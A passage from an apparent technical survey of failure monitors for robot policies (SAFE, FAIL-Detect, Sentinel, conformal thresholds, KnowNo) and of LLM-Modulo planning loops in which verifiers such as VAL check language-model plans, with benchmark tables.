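2. A small network *g* turns the list into a single number, and the function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. The failure score is the running total, s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).
4. If the total exceeds the threshold for that moment, the monitor raises an alarm.

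A second version replaces the running total with a small network that has a memory.

Training only requires people to label each run as a success or a failure. It raises the scores at every step of a failed run and lowers them at every step of a successful one, even though the first half of a failed run may have been faultless. Training usually takes less than a minute, and computing each score takes less than a millisecond. Collecting the runs is most of the work. On a real arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks.

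The researchers also compared all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run, because one of the simulators ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds. Failed runs in that simulator therefore always last longest, and a monitor that only counted time would look perfect.

The table shows AUROC for the running-total version. The last column gives the best of up to 17 other methods, chosen separately for each row.

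| Policy and test | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Best alternative on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, simulated | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0 reproduction, second simulator | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Over the four simulated tests, SAFE averaged 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best single alternative. On the real arm, its score fell from 0.87 on the ten tasks used in training to 0.64 on three new ones, where it gave only a weak warning of failure. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were too varied for their failures to share a pattern.

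### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a running monitor must use a single one. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, can set that threshold from past successful runs. Suppose a robot has completed a skill 49 times, and its engineers accept a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. They record the highest failure score from each run, because a single score above the threshold triggers an alarm. They then use the 45th smallest of these 49 scores as the threshold.

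Now the robot makes another successful run. If this run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in a ranking of all 50 runs. It causes a false alarm only if it is above the threshold, which means a place from 46 to 50. The probability is 5/50, or 10%. (The precise condition is that the runs are *exchangeable*, so that every order of the 50 is equally likely.) In general, with *n* successful runs and a target α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

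k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and P(false alarm | success) ≤ α.

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 49 runs that the engineers might have recorded. If their runs were unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. The actual rate varies from one threshold to another, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A 10% target needs at least nine successful runs, and a 5% target needs at least 19.

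This calculation uses only successful runs, so it gives no guarantee about missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the 10% target and miss 90% of failures. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee on detecting failures would also require failed runs.

A single threshold suits SAFE badly because its score keeps growing during a run. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes with time, built in the same way as in FAIL-Detect. The software divides the successful runs into two groups. From the first, it calculates the average score at each moment and the normal spread around it. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest excess over the average, measured in units of that spread. A ranking of these excesses, like the one above, gives a multiplier *h*:

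threshold(t) = average(t) + h × spread(t).

SAFE sets its alarm threshold using runs of familiar tasks and then monitors new tasks, whose runs may look different. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its target on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

### FAIL-Detect: learning only from successes

FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs, because a robot's next failure may look different from every failure in a monitor's training data. Xu and colleagues show six ways one policy failed to put a square nut on a peg. The robot dropped the nut early, dropped it late, never picked it up, or left it on the peg at one of three wrong angles.

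Its most reliable score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger values than familiar ones, so the failure score is the sum of the squared values. Calculating it took about 0.04 seconds per step.

The researchers tested several such scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or wiped up a spill. Balanced accuracy with the best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A team that has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

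This kind of monitor works less well on new tasks because they look unusual even when nothing is wrong. Gu and colleagues adapted two of FAIL-Detect's scores to a VLA's hidden states and also gave them failure data. The noise-based score reached an AUROC of 0.80 on familiar simulated tasks, compared with 0.81 for SAFE, but only 0.71 on new tasks, compared with 0.78 for SAFE.

### Sentinel: one check for erratic robots, another for stuck ones

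Agia and colleagues divide failures into two types. In an erratic failure, the robot jitters or switches between conflicting plans, and someone may need to stop it quickly. In a failure of progress, the robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing, or stands still.

Sentinel detects erratic failures with a statistical check named STAC. A policy may have several good plans in the same situation, so comparing one old plan with one new plan would raise needless alarms. STAC instead draws a whole batch of plans each time and measures the distance *D* between successive batches where they overlap in time. It then adds up the distances:

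score = D(batch 1, batch 2) + D(batch 2, batch 3) + …

A vision-language model checks for failures of progress using the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. In 2024, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that is merely stuck does not need urgent attention. An alarm from either check stops the robot.

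The table shows a simulated task in which two robots close boxes of unfamiliar sizes and a real-world task in which a robot pushes a chair.

| Task | Check | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Close a box | GPT-4o | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Close a box | Both | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Push a chair | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
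| Push a chair | GPT-4o | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Push a chair | Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The box task shows why an unusual scene is a poor sign of failure. The policy closed 41% of the unfamiliar boxes, but three monitors that measured how much the scene differed from earlier scenes raised an alarm in all of those successful runs. GPT-4o also raised an alarm in all of them when it received a single image instead of a video.

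STAC did well on the boxes because most of those failures were erratic. In another test, where most failures were a lack of progress, it detected only 44% of failures. Adding the VLM raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

The chair results come from ten successes and ten failures, so the differences between the checks could be due to chance. The researchers also had only ten successful runs for setting STAC's threshold. With so few runs, even a threshold at the highest recorded score guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 1/11, or about 9%.

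### Early warning or accuracy

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem when the skill rarely fails. If it succeeds 95 times in 100, a monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 10% will raise nine or ten false alarms and can detect at most five failures.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of changing only STAC's threshold, comparing the original constant threshold with one that changes over time. They ran STAC on four simulated tasks, each with the normal camera position and with a camera that shifted during the run. Times are in simulation steps, and the accuracy measure gives more weight to the rarer outcome.

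| Task | Average successful run | Alarm, constant | Alarm, changing | Accuracy, constant | Accuracy, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg, normal camera | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Pass a hammer, shifted camera | 484 | 638 | 241 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Move a can, shifted camera | 116 | 386 | 208 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

With the constant threshold, the alarm came on average after a successful run would have ended, so it was little better than judging the finished attempt. The changing threshold raised alarms sooner in all eight settings, and was more accurate in five and less accurate in three, including the last two rows of the table.

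STAC is also slow to compute. With 256 plans per batch, it took 1.45 seconds per step, about 36 times as long as FAIL-Detect's noise-based score, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their tests on the real robot.

Gu and colleagues had people watch the failed runs and mark when they would have intervened. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. With π0-FAST in simulation and a 15% false-alarm target, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so SAFE's scores at that point can reflect only the task and the starting scene. They are closer to SayCan's affordances than to the detection of a slip.

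Even human annotators saw no early sign of some failures. When a run looked fine until time ran out, they marked the failure at the very end.

### Changed lighting, objects and wording

The limit on false alarms depends on new runs resembling old ones, and everyday changes can make them too different. Xu and colleagues set FAIL-Detect's threshold in familiar scenes, then gave the real robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Detection got worse with most of the scores they tried, and in some cases nearly every successful run triggered an alarm. Thresholds set on successful runs from the changed scene worked better, but someone first has to record those runs. They add that many of the successes in changed scenes were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable.

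In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They repeated tasks with extra objects on the table, different backgrounds or reworded instructions, and added these runs to both the monitor's training data and the data that set its threshold. They then tested the monitor on a real arm with clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects, new tasks and new starting positions, and in simulation with similar changes.

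They report F1, which counts correct alarms against both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed failures).

The table averages F1 over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
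| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row, but with π0 on the real arm, both had lower F1 scores than a program that always answers "failure". That program does well on F1, as it does on plain accuracy, when failures are common. Its F1 score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of these runs failed.

The average also includes targets nobody would choose, such as 90%. At a 10% target, with π0 on the real arm, SAFE's F1 was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30. Since 58% of the runs were failures, an F1 of 0.17 means SAFE probably detected fewer than one failure in five.

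More variety in the training runs did not always help. In simulation, combining extra objects with reworded instructions gave a higher F1 than either alone, but replacing both with a wider mix of lighting, table textures and sentence forms generally lowered F1. A monitor trained entirely in simulation, with its threshold set on real runs under changed conditions, averaged an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that changes not covered by the added runs can still cause errors, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

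A monitor can avoid using hidden states and so work with more than one policy. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict a compressed version of what the camera will show, based on recent images and the movements the policy is about to make. A second network computes the failure score from the series of predictions. It needs the history because the same image can mean different things. A toy on the table is normal before a grasp, but after a lift it means that the grasp failed. On real robots, a version without memory had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for the full version.

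Foresight's advantage was largest on long tasks. On simulated household chores that averaged more than 8,500 steps, its balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative, a version of SAFE. The gap in AUROC was smaller, at 0.76 against 0.72.

Zhang and colleagues did not test lighting or wording separately, but they did test a change of policy. On a real arm, a monitor trained on runs by a VLA called π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94 on runs by ACT, a simpler policy. A monitor trained on ACT runs reached only 0.56 on π0.5 runs. They suggest this is because π0.5 recovers from mistakes. If it misses a toy lion, it may pick up the banana first and then return for the lion. ACT tends to fail after such a miss, so a monitor trained only on ACT runs may classify the recovery as a failure. The world model also needs a lot of computation, which makes it hard to run on the robot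 itself or to use for fast movements.

### KnowNo: asking a person before acting

Conformal prediction can also help before the robot moves. Suppose someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The wrong choice could start a fire. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) designed KnowNo so that the robot asks which bowl the person means.

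In KnowNo, a language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. These probabilities may be overconfident, so the system checks them against past requests that people have labeled with the right step. Each past request's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right step. With 49 requests and a 10% error target, the threshold is again the 45th smallest score.

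Suppose this is 0.70. The robot then keeps every step with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If the request mentions the plastic bowl and the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, only one remains and the robot acts. It also asks if no step reaches 0.30. (These numbers are invented.)

By the same ranking argument, the steps kept include the right one for at least 90% of new requests, on average, as long as new requests resemble the old ones. If the person also always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right step at least that often. KnowNo can limit wrong choices because its past data include the right answers, whereas a monitor calibrated only on successful runs can limit only false alarms.

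The guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks the person. A language model with uninformative probabilities could reach the same 90% by leaving almost every decision to the person. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step, so the robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it.

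## LLM-Modulo in classical planning: a program that checks every plan

KnowNo needs a set of past requests to limit its mistakes. A verifier can test each plan without past requests if the task's rules are written down. *Classical planning* deals with such tasks. The planner knows the whole starting state, every action has one certain effect, and nothing changes unless the plan changes it. Many puzzles meet these conditions, as do simplified models of parcel delivery and lift control, but a real kitchen doesn't.

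### Propose, check and try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own, but that they are good at suggesting candidates. Their framework, LLM-Modulo, pairs a language model with outside critics in a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. Software converts the plan into the format that each critic needs. This can be another language model.
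3. The critics check the plan.
4. If every hard critic accepts it, the system outputs the plan and stops.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop returns to step 1 until it reaches a limit on rounds.

A *hard critic* checks correctness, such as whether each action is possible, a delivery meets its deadline or a truck has enough fuel. A *soft critic* checks style, such as whether a plan is easy to follow or suits the user's preferences. Kambhampati and colleagues allow language models to be soft critics but not hard ones, because a wrong judgement about style cannot let an invalid plan through.

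A critic's objection can be a bare "no", the first error, a list of all the errors or a suggested repair. The controller has to combine the objections of several critics into one consistent prompt. If the model keeps proposing similar plans, the controller can also change the prompt to get a different kind.

People help write the rules of a domain and fill in missing details of a problem, but they stay out of the loop. Someone who keeps telling the model what to try next may end up doing the planning without noticing. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

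### A faulty plan with three blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test domain in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. *ARBOR* (2026) reprints its rules from PlanBench, a planning benchmark for language models. The hand can hold one block at a time, and a block is *clear* if it has nothing on top of it and is not in the hand. Building a tower from loose blocks takes two of the four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
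|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

The verifier keeps the current state *s* as a set of facts. An action *a* is possible if the set contains all its preconditions. The verifier then removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true:

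if pre(a) ⊆ s, then s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Suppose a red, a blue and a yellow block are on the table. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. The language model takes the two parts of the goal in the order in which they appear, and the verifier runs its plan:

1. *Pick up red.* Red is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty, so the action is possible. The hand now holds red.
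2. *Stack red on blue.* The hand holds red and blue is clear, so this is possible too. Red is now on blue, the hand is empty, and blue is no longer clear.
3. *Pick up blue.* Blue is on the table and the hand is empty, but blue is not clear. The verifier stops before the fourth action, stacking blue on yellow.

The message to the model might read: "Step 3, pick up blue, is impossible because blue is not clear after step 2." If the next plan stacks blue on yellow and then red on blue, all four actions are possible and the final state satisfies both parts of the goal, so the verifier accepts the plan.

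If the first plan had ended after step 2, every action would have been possible, but the verifier would still have rejected the plan because blue was not on yellow. VAL, the verifier in most of the experiments below, makes the same two checks. It tries to execute each action in order and then compares the final state with the goal, according to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025).

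### Why an accepted plan obeys the rules

LLM-Modulo is sound if its hard critics are. Let Cᵢ(x) = 1 mean that hard critic *i* accepts plan *x*. With *k* hard critics,

output x ⇒ C₁(x) = … = C_k(x) = 1 ⇒ x obeys every critic's rules.

The first step of the argument is the loop's acceptance rule, and the second is the definition of a sound critic. Neither depends on the quality of the language model. If a program that strung actions together at random replaced the model, the loop would still never output an invalid plan, though it would rarely output any plan at all.

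Completeness does depend on the model. Suppose the model receives the same prompt every time and has a probability *p* of writing a valid plan. The probability that *n* independent attempts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.2 of producing a valid plan, 15 independent attempts will find one 96% of the time, but if *p* = 0, no number of attempts is enough. Objections can raise *p* but are not guaranteed to. The loop also cannot distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one, because it can run out of rounds on either. A complete classical planner, given enough time and memory, can prove that no plan exists by ruling out every possibility.

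Soundness also requires a verifier without programming errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in existing validators. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, point out that most planning competitions rely on VAL, whose low-level C++ code makes it harder to inspect. Parts of PDDL are also ambiguous, so two validators can give different results for the same plan. Both teams defined a valid plan exactly in Isabelle/HOL, software for checking mathematical proofs, and proved that their own validators follow the definition. These proofs don't show whether the domain model is missing a rule, which is a bigger problem in travel planning than in stacking blocks.

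Translation can also introduce errors. If a language model accidentally repairs a plan while converting it to PDDL, the verifier will accept the repaired version even though the original is invalid. The system therefore has to output the version it checked.

### GPT-4 with the VAL checker

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested this loop before it had a name. They used three domains: Blocksworld, Logistics (in which trucks and planes deliver packages) and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading words, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". The researchers took 50 problems in each domain that GPT-4 had got wrong and gave it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds.

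| Domain | Correct at first attempt | Failures corrected with VAL | Average rounds when corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 26 of 600 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

Kambhampati and colleagues later cited the 82%, 70% and 10% as GPT-4's performance with VAL, but these percentages cover only problems that GPT-4 had already failed. If the 50 failures in each domain were typical, the loop would have solved about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems, 74% of the Logistics problems and 14% of the disguised ones. The Blocksworld estimate fits a separate experiment in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), where a language model with VAL solved 88 of 100 problems.

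The disguise does not affect a classical planner, which uses only the logical form of the rules. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance therefore suggested that it was relying on the everyday meanings of the words. VAL still rejected every invalid plan, but GPT-4 never produced a valid one for 45 of the 50 disguised problems.

### Self-critique and plain resampling

Early attempts to have language models check their own plans, which would save the work of writing formal rules, had discouraging results. In the 2023 experiment, a model that criticised its own Blocksworld plans solved 55 of 100 problems, compared with 88 when VAL checked the plans in the same loop.

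*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, ICLR 2025) extended the comparison to two other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. The last two columns give the results when the researchers removed the feedback, repeated the original prompt and let a sound verifier pick out any correct answer.

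| Puzzle | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier, "wrong" only | Verifier, first error | Verifier, 15 fresh attempts | Verifier, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. The loop then replaced them with worse ones until it ran out of rounds. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It judged plans more accurately in ordinary Blocksworld, where it rejected 24 of 155 correct plans and accepted 64 of 345 faulty ones. Self-critique raised its score there by 15 points.

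Fifteen fresh attempts, checked by the verifier but given no feedback, achieved at least 60% of the largest gain from feedback on every puzzle. Twenty-five attempts beat every kind of feedback on every puzzle except Blocksworld. The verifier was essential, because choosing the most common of 15 answers without it produced scores within two points of those from a single answer.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier, but their Blocksworld results support this less clearly. GPT-4 reached 87% when told the first error in its plan and 60% when told only that the plan was wrong, a gap too large to attribute to chance. An error message saying that a block isn't clear seems to have helped when the model could interpret the words.

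The resampling figures also illustrate the limit on completeness. If GPT-4's chance of solving each Blocksworld problem had been 40% per attempt, it would have solved almost all of them within 15 attempts. It solved 68%, so its chance must have been close to zero on many of the rest.

Resampling requires less input text per attempt because the prompt doesn't grow. With feedback, each prompt contains all the earlier plans and the checker's responses to them. If every round adds as much text as the original prompt, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 prompts' worth of text over 15 rounds, instead of 15.

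### Self-critique that imitates a checker

A later Google DeepMind study got much better results from self-critique. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave the critic the PDDL rules and told it to go through the plan one action at a time. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held and write out the resulting state. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

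| Domain | First plan | Self-critique | Same loop with VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

The first and last rows used a majority vote among five critiques. Without the vote, self-critique on the smaller Blocksworld problems reached 85.5%.

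The improvement depended on making the model check plans as a verifier would. In a test on 1,000 validation problems with up to seven blocks, the full instructions raised success from 56% without critique to about 80%. Success was 64% when the researchers removed the rules and the step-by-step procedure and asked only for a check of each action, and 57.5% when they made a general request to reason about the plan.

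So the finding that self-critique makes plans worse does not hold in general, even for models from 2024. But the most common error in this study was accepting an invalid plan, which explains most of the 13-point gap on the larger Blocksworld problems. The loop also used about eight model calls per solved problem, or 17 with the five-way vote.

Bohnet and colleagues argue that a perfect verifier is unrealistic for most planning tasks. But in their experiments, the critic's prompt already contained the PDDL rules that VAL needs, so VAL could have done the same check without any model calls. Self-critique is more useful for tasks whose rules exist only in ordinary language.

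### Can language models plan now?

Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models cannot plan, based on results from models such as GPT-4, which produced valid plans for about 12% of problems on average. They argued that such models retrieve something resembling a plan from their training text rather than working one out. Fine-tuning had also helped little. GPT-3, an older model, solved only about 20% of Blocksworld problems after training on 1,000 solved examples. For comparison, 39 of 50 people solved the Blocksworld problem they were given.

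Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, soon weakened this case. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the same 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 52.8% when the original words were replaced with misleading ones and 37.3% when they were replaced with random strings. On 110 longer problems, which need at least 20 steps, it solved 24%.

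The strongest evidence against the claim comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which now includes models from 2026. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt without tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

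| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini's lead of 11 problems is small, but a model that matches such a planner on new problems can plan in any ordinary sense.

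Every language model still did worse with random names, though Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains by their structure alone, so recalling similar problems may have helped it there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

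The ability is still uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule and Hauswirth (2026) found that the best method in which a language model wrote the plan directly reached 74.5% on a benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains.

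Results on PlanBench itself also vary widely between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash alone solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four PlanBench domains, while GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7% and 49%. These figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues, because a language model graded the answers against a reference solution and may have rejected other valid solutions. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% in the same tests, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect how the researchers ran it more than its ability.

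Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more specific criticism in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 1,040 planning questions to 11 open models and found that the pattern of right and wrong answers fitted best with two separate abilities. One is judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, which improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other is working out which states are reachable and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. This barely improved, even when the models could keep notes on the states they had explored. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the frontier models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

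### What a verifier adds to a strong planner

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. Without VAL, a user would have had no reliable way to tell those answers from the 245 valid plans. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, far more than anyone would want to check by hand. People can miss mistakes even in short plans. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues showed 48 participants GPT-4's suggestions for Blocksworld problems, and three participants accepted a wrong one.

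Rare errors also add up over many plans. If a planner is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one invalid plan in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a sound verifier, the system never returns a plan that breaks the written rules, but it sometimes returns no plan.

A verifier also helps a capable model by letting it try again after a failed plan. On the 110 long Blocksworld problems, o1-preview's success rate rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds of verifier feedback. GPT-4 had needed feedback even for short problems. The stronger model extended the range of problems on which the loop worked, but it still benefited from the verifier.

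The loop is also useful when a goal is impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could solve them. Without a verifier, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible, wrote full plans for 54, and returned empty plans without explanation for the other 19. VAL would reject all 73 plans, although it could not prove the goals impossible.

A verifier can also help train the planner. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on plans that the critics have accepted, since these are all correct under the rules. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses an exact validator in this way to train models to recover from mistakes. Its 9,132 Blocksworld problems have up to 12 blocks and need up to 39 actions.

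### Model calls, prices and classical planners

The average number of rounds per corrected plan understates how many calls the loop needs, because it leaves out the calls made on problems that the loop never solves. In the GPT-4 experiment with VAL, each corrected Blocksworld problem took 4.7 calls on average, counting the first plan. If the nine uncorrected problems used all 15 rounds, the average rises to about eight calls per corrected problem. The same assumption gives 11 for Logistics and about 150 for Mystery Blocksworld.

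Reasoning models cost more per call, but they also solve more. Valmeekam and colleagues published the prices they paid for o1-preview in 2024, from which the cost of each solved problem follows:

| Problems | Solved alone | Cost per solution | Solved with verifier | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 26 of 110 | $2.00 | 108 of 110 | $1.29 |
| Sokoban | 7 of 55 | $6.13 | 24 of 55 | $8.47 |
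| Graph colouring, larger networks | 32 of 50 | $0.83 | 47 of 50 | $1.19 |

Adding the verifier raised the total cost in all three cases, from $52 to $139 for the Blocksworld problems. But it lowered the cost of each Blocksworld solution, because the feedback turned most of the failures into successes. A small model with a verifier can also solve more problems for less money than a larger model without one. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of verifier feedback, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

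Where a classical planner applies, it is much faster than any of these. The widely used planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of the standard Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and failed to solve 2% of them. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when such a solver can handle a problem, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than LLM-Modulo. Since VAL needs a domain model, a team using VAL can often give the same model to a classical planner.

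This advantage shrinks on harder problems. A classical planner may be complete in principle and still run out of time or memory, as Scorpion Maidu did on 126 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in different domains, so running both and keeping any plan that passed VAL would have solved at least 279 problems, compared with 245 for the better of the two. The language model would have used most of the computing resources. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 GB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GB of graphics memory.

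A classical planner can also use a language model's plan as a starting point. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues passed GPT-4's plans, most of them faulty, to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft until it is valid. Starting from these drafts, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps in Blocksworld, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan, and 51.3 in Logistics, compared with 77.5. In Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's drafts were poor, they did not reduce the number of steps.

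LLM-Modulo has a clearer advantage when no classical planner can handle the whole problem. A planner needs every rule in one formal language, which limits what the rules can express. LLM-Modulo's critics can each use their own method, so one can run a simulator, another can add up a budget, and a third can be a person who checks for anything objectionable. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of NASA missions, where human and automated critics can each report only that they have no objection to a plan.

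## Travel planning: when the rules themselves are incomplete

People make travel requests in ordinary language, not PDDL, and may leave some conditions unstated. A traveller might ask for three days at the beach for under $1,400 and assume that the room will be in the right town and that there will be a way home. To use LLM-Modulo on such a request, someone has to write programs that check a plan against both the stated and the unstated conditions, and the loop guarantees only the conditions those programs check.

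### From a request to checking programs

In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Flights, restaurants, attractions and rooms come from a fixed database of about four million records, so every system works with the same prices and timetables. A plan has to pass 13 checks. Eight of them cover common sense:

- everything in the plan exists in the database
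- nothing important is missing, such as a room for one of the nights
- each day's activities are in that day's city
- the route between cities is sensible
- no restaurant appears twice
- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport don't conflict, as flying and driving one's own car would
- the stay in each room is at least as long as its minimum

The other five cover the traveller's wishes on budget, room type, house rules (such as whether pets are allowed), cuisine and transport.

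Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, turned these checks into critics. The planner's itinerary is ordinary text, so a language model first rewrites it in a fixed format, with fields for each day's city, transport, meals, attractions and room. One critic checks for missing fields. The others compare the fields with the database and the request. The loop runs for up to ten rounds, and each new prompt lists all the errors the critics found.

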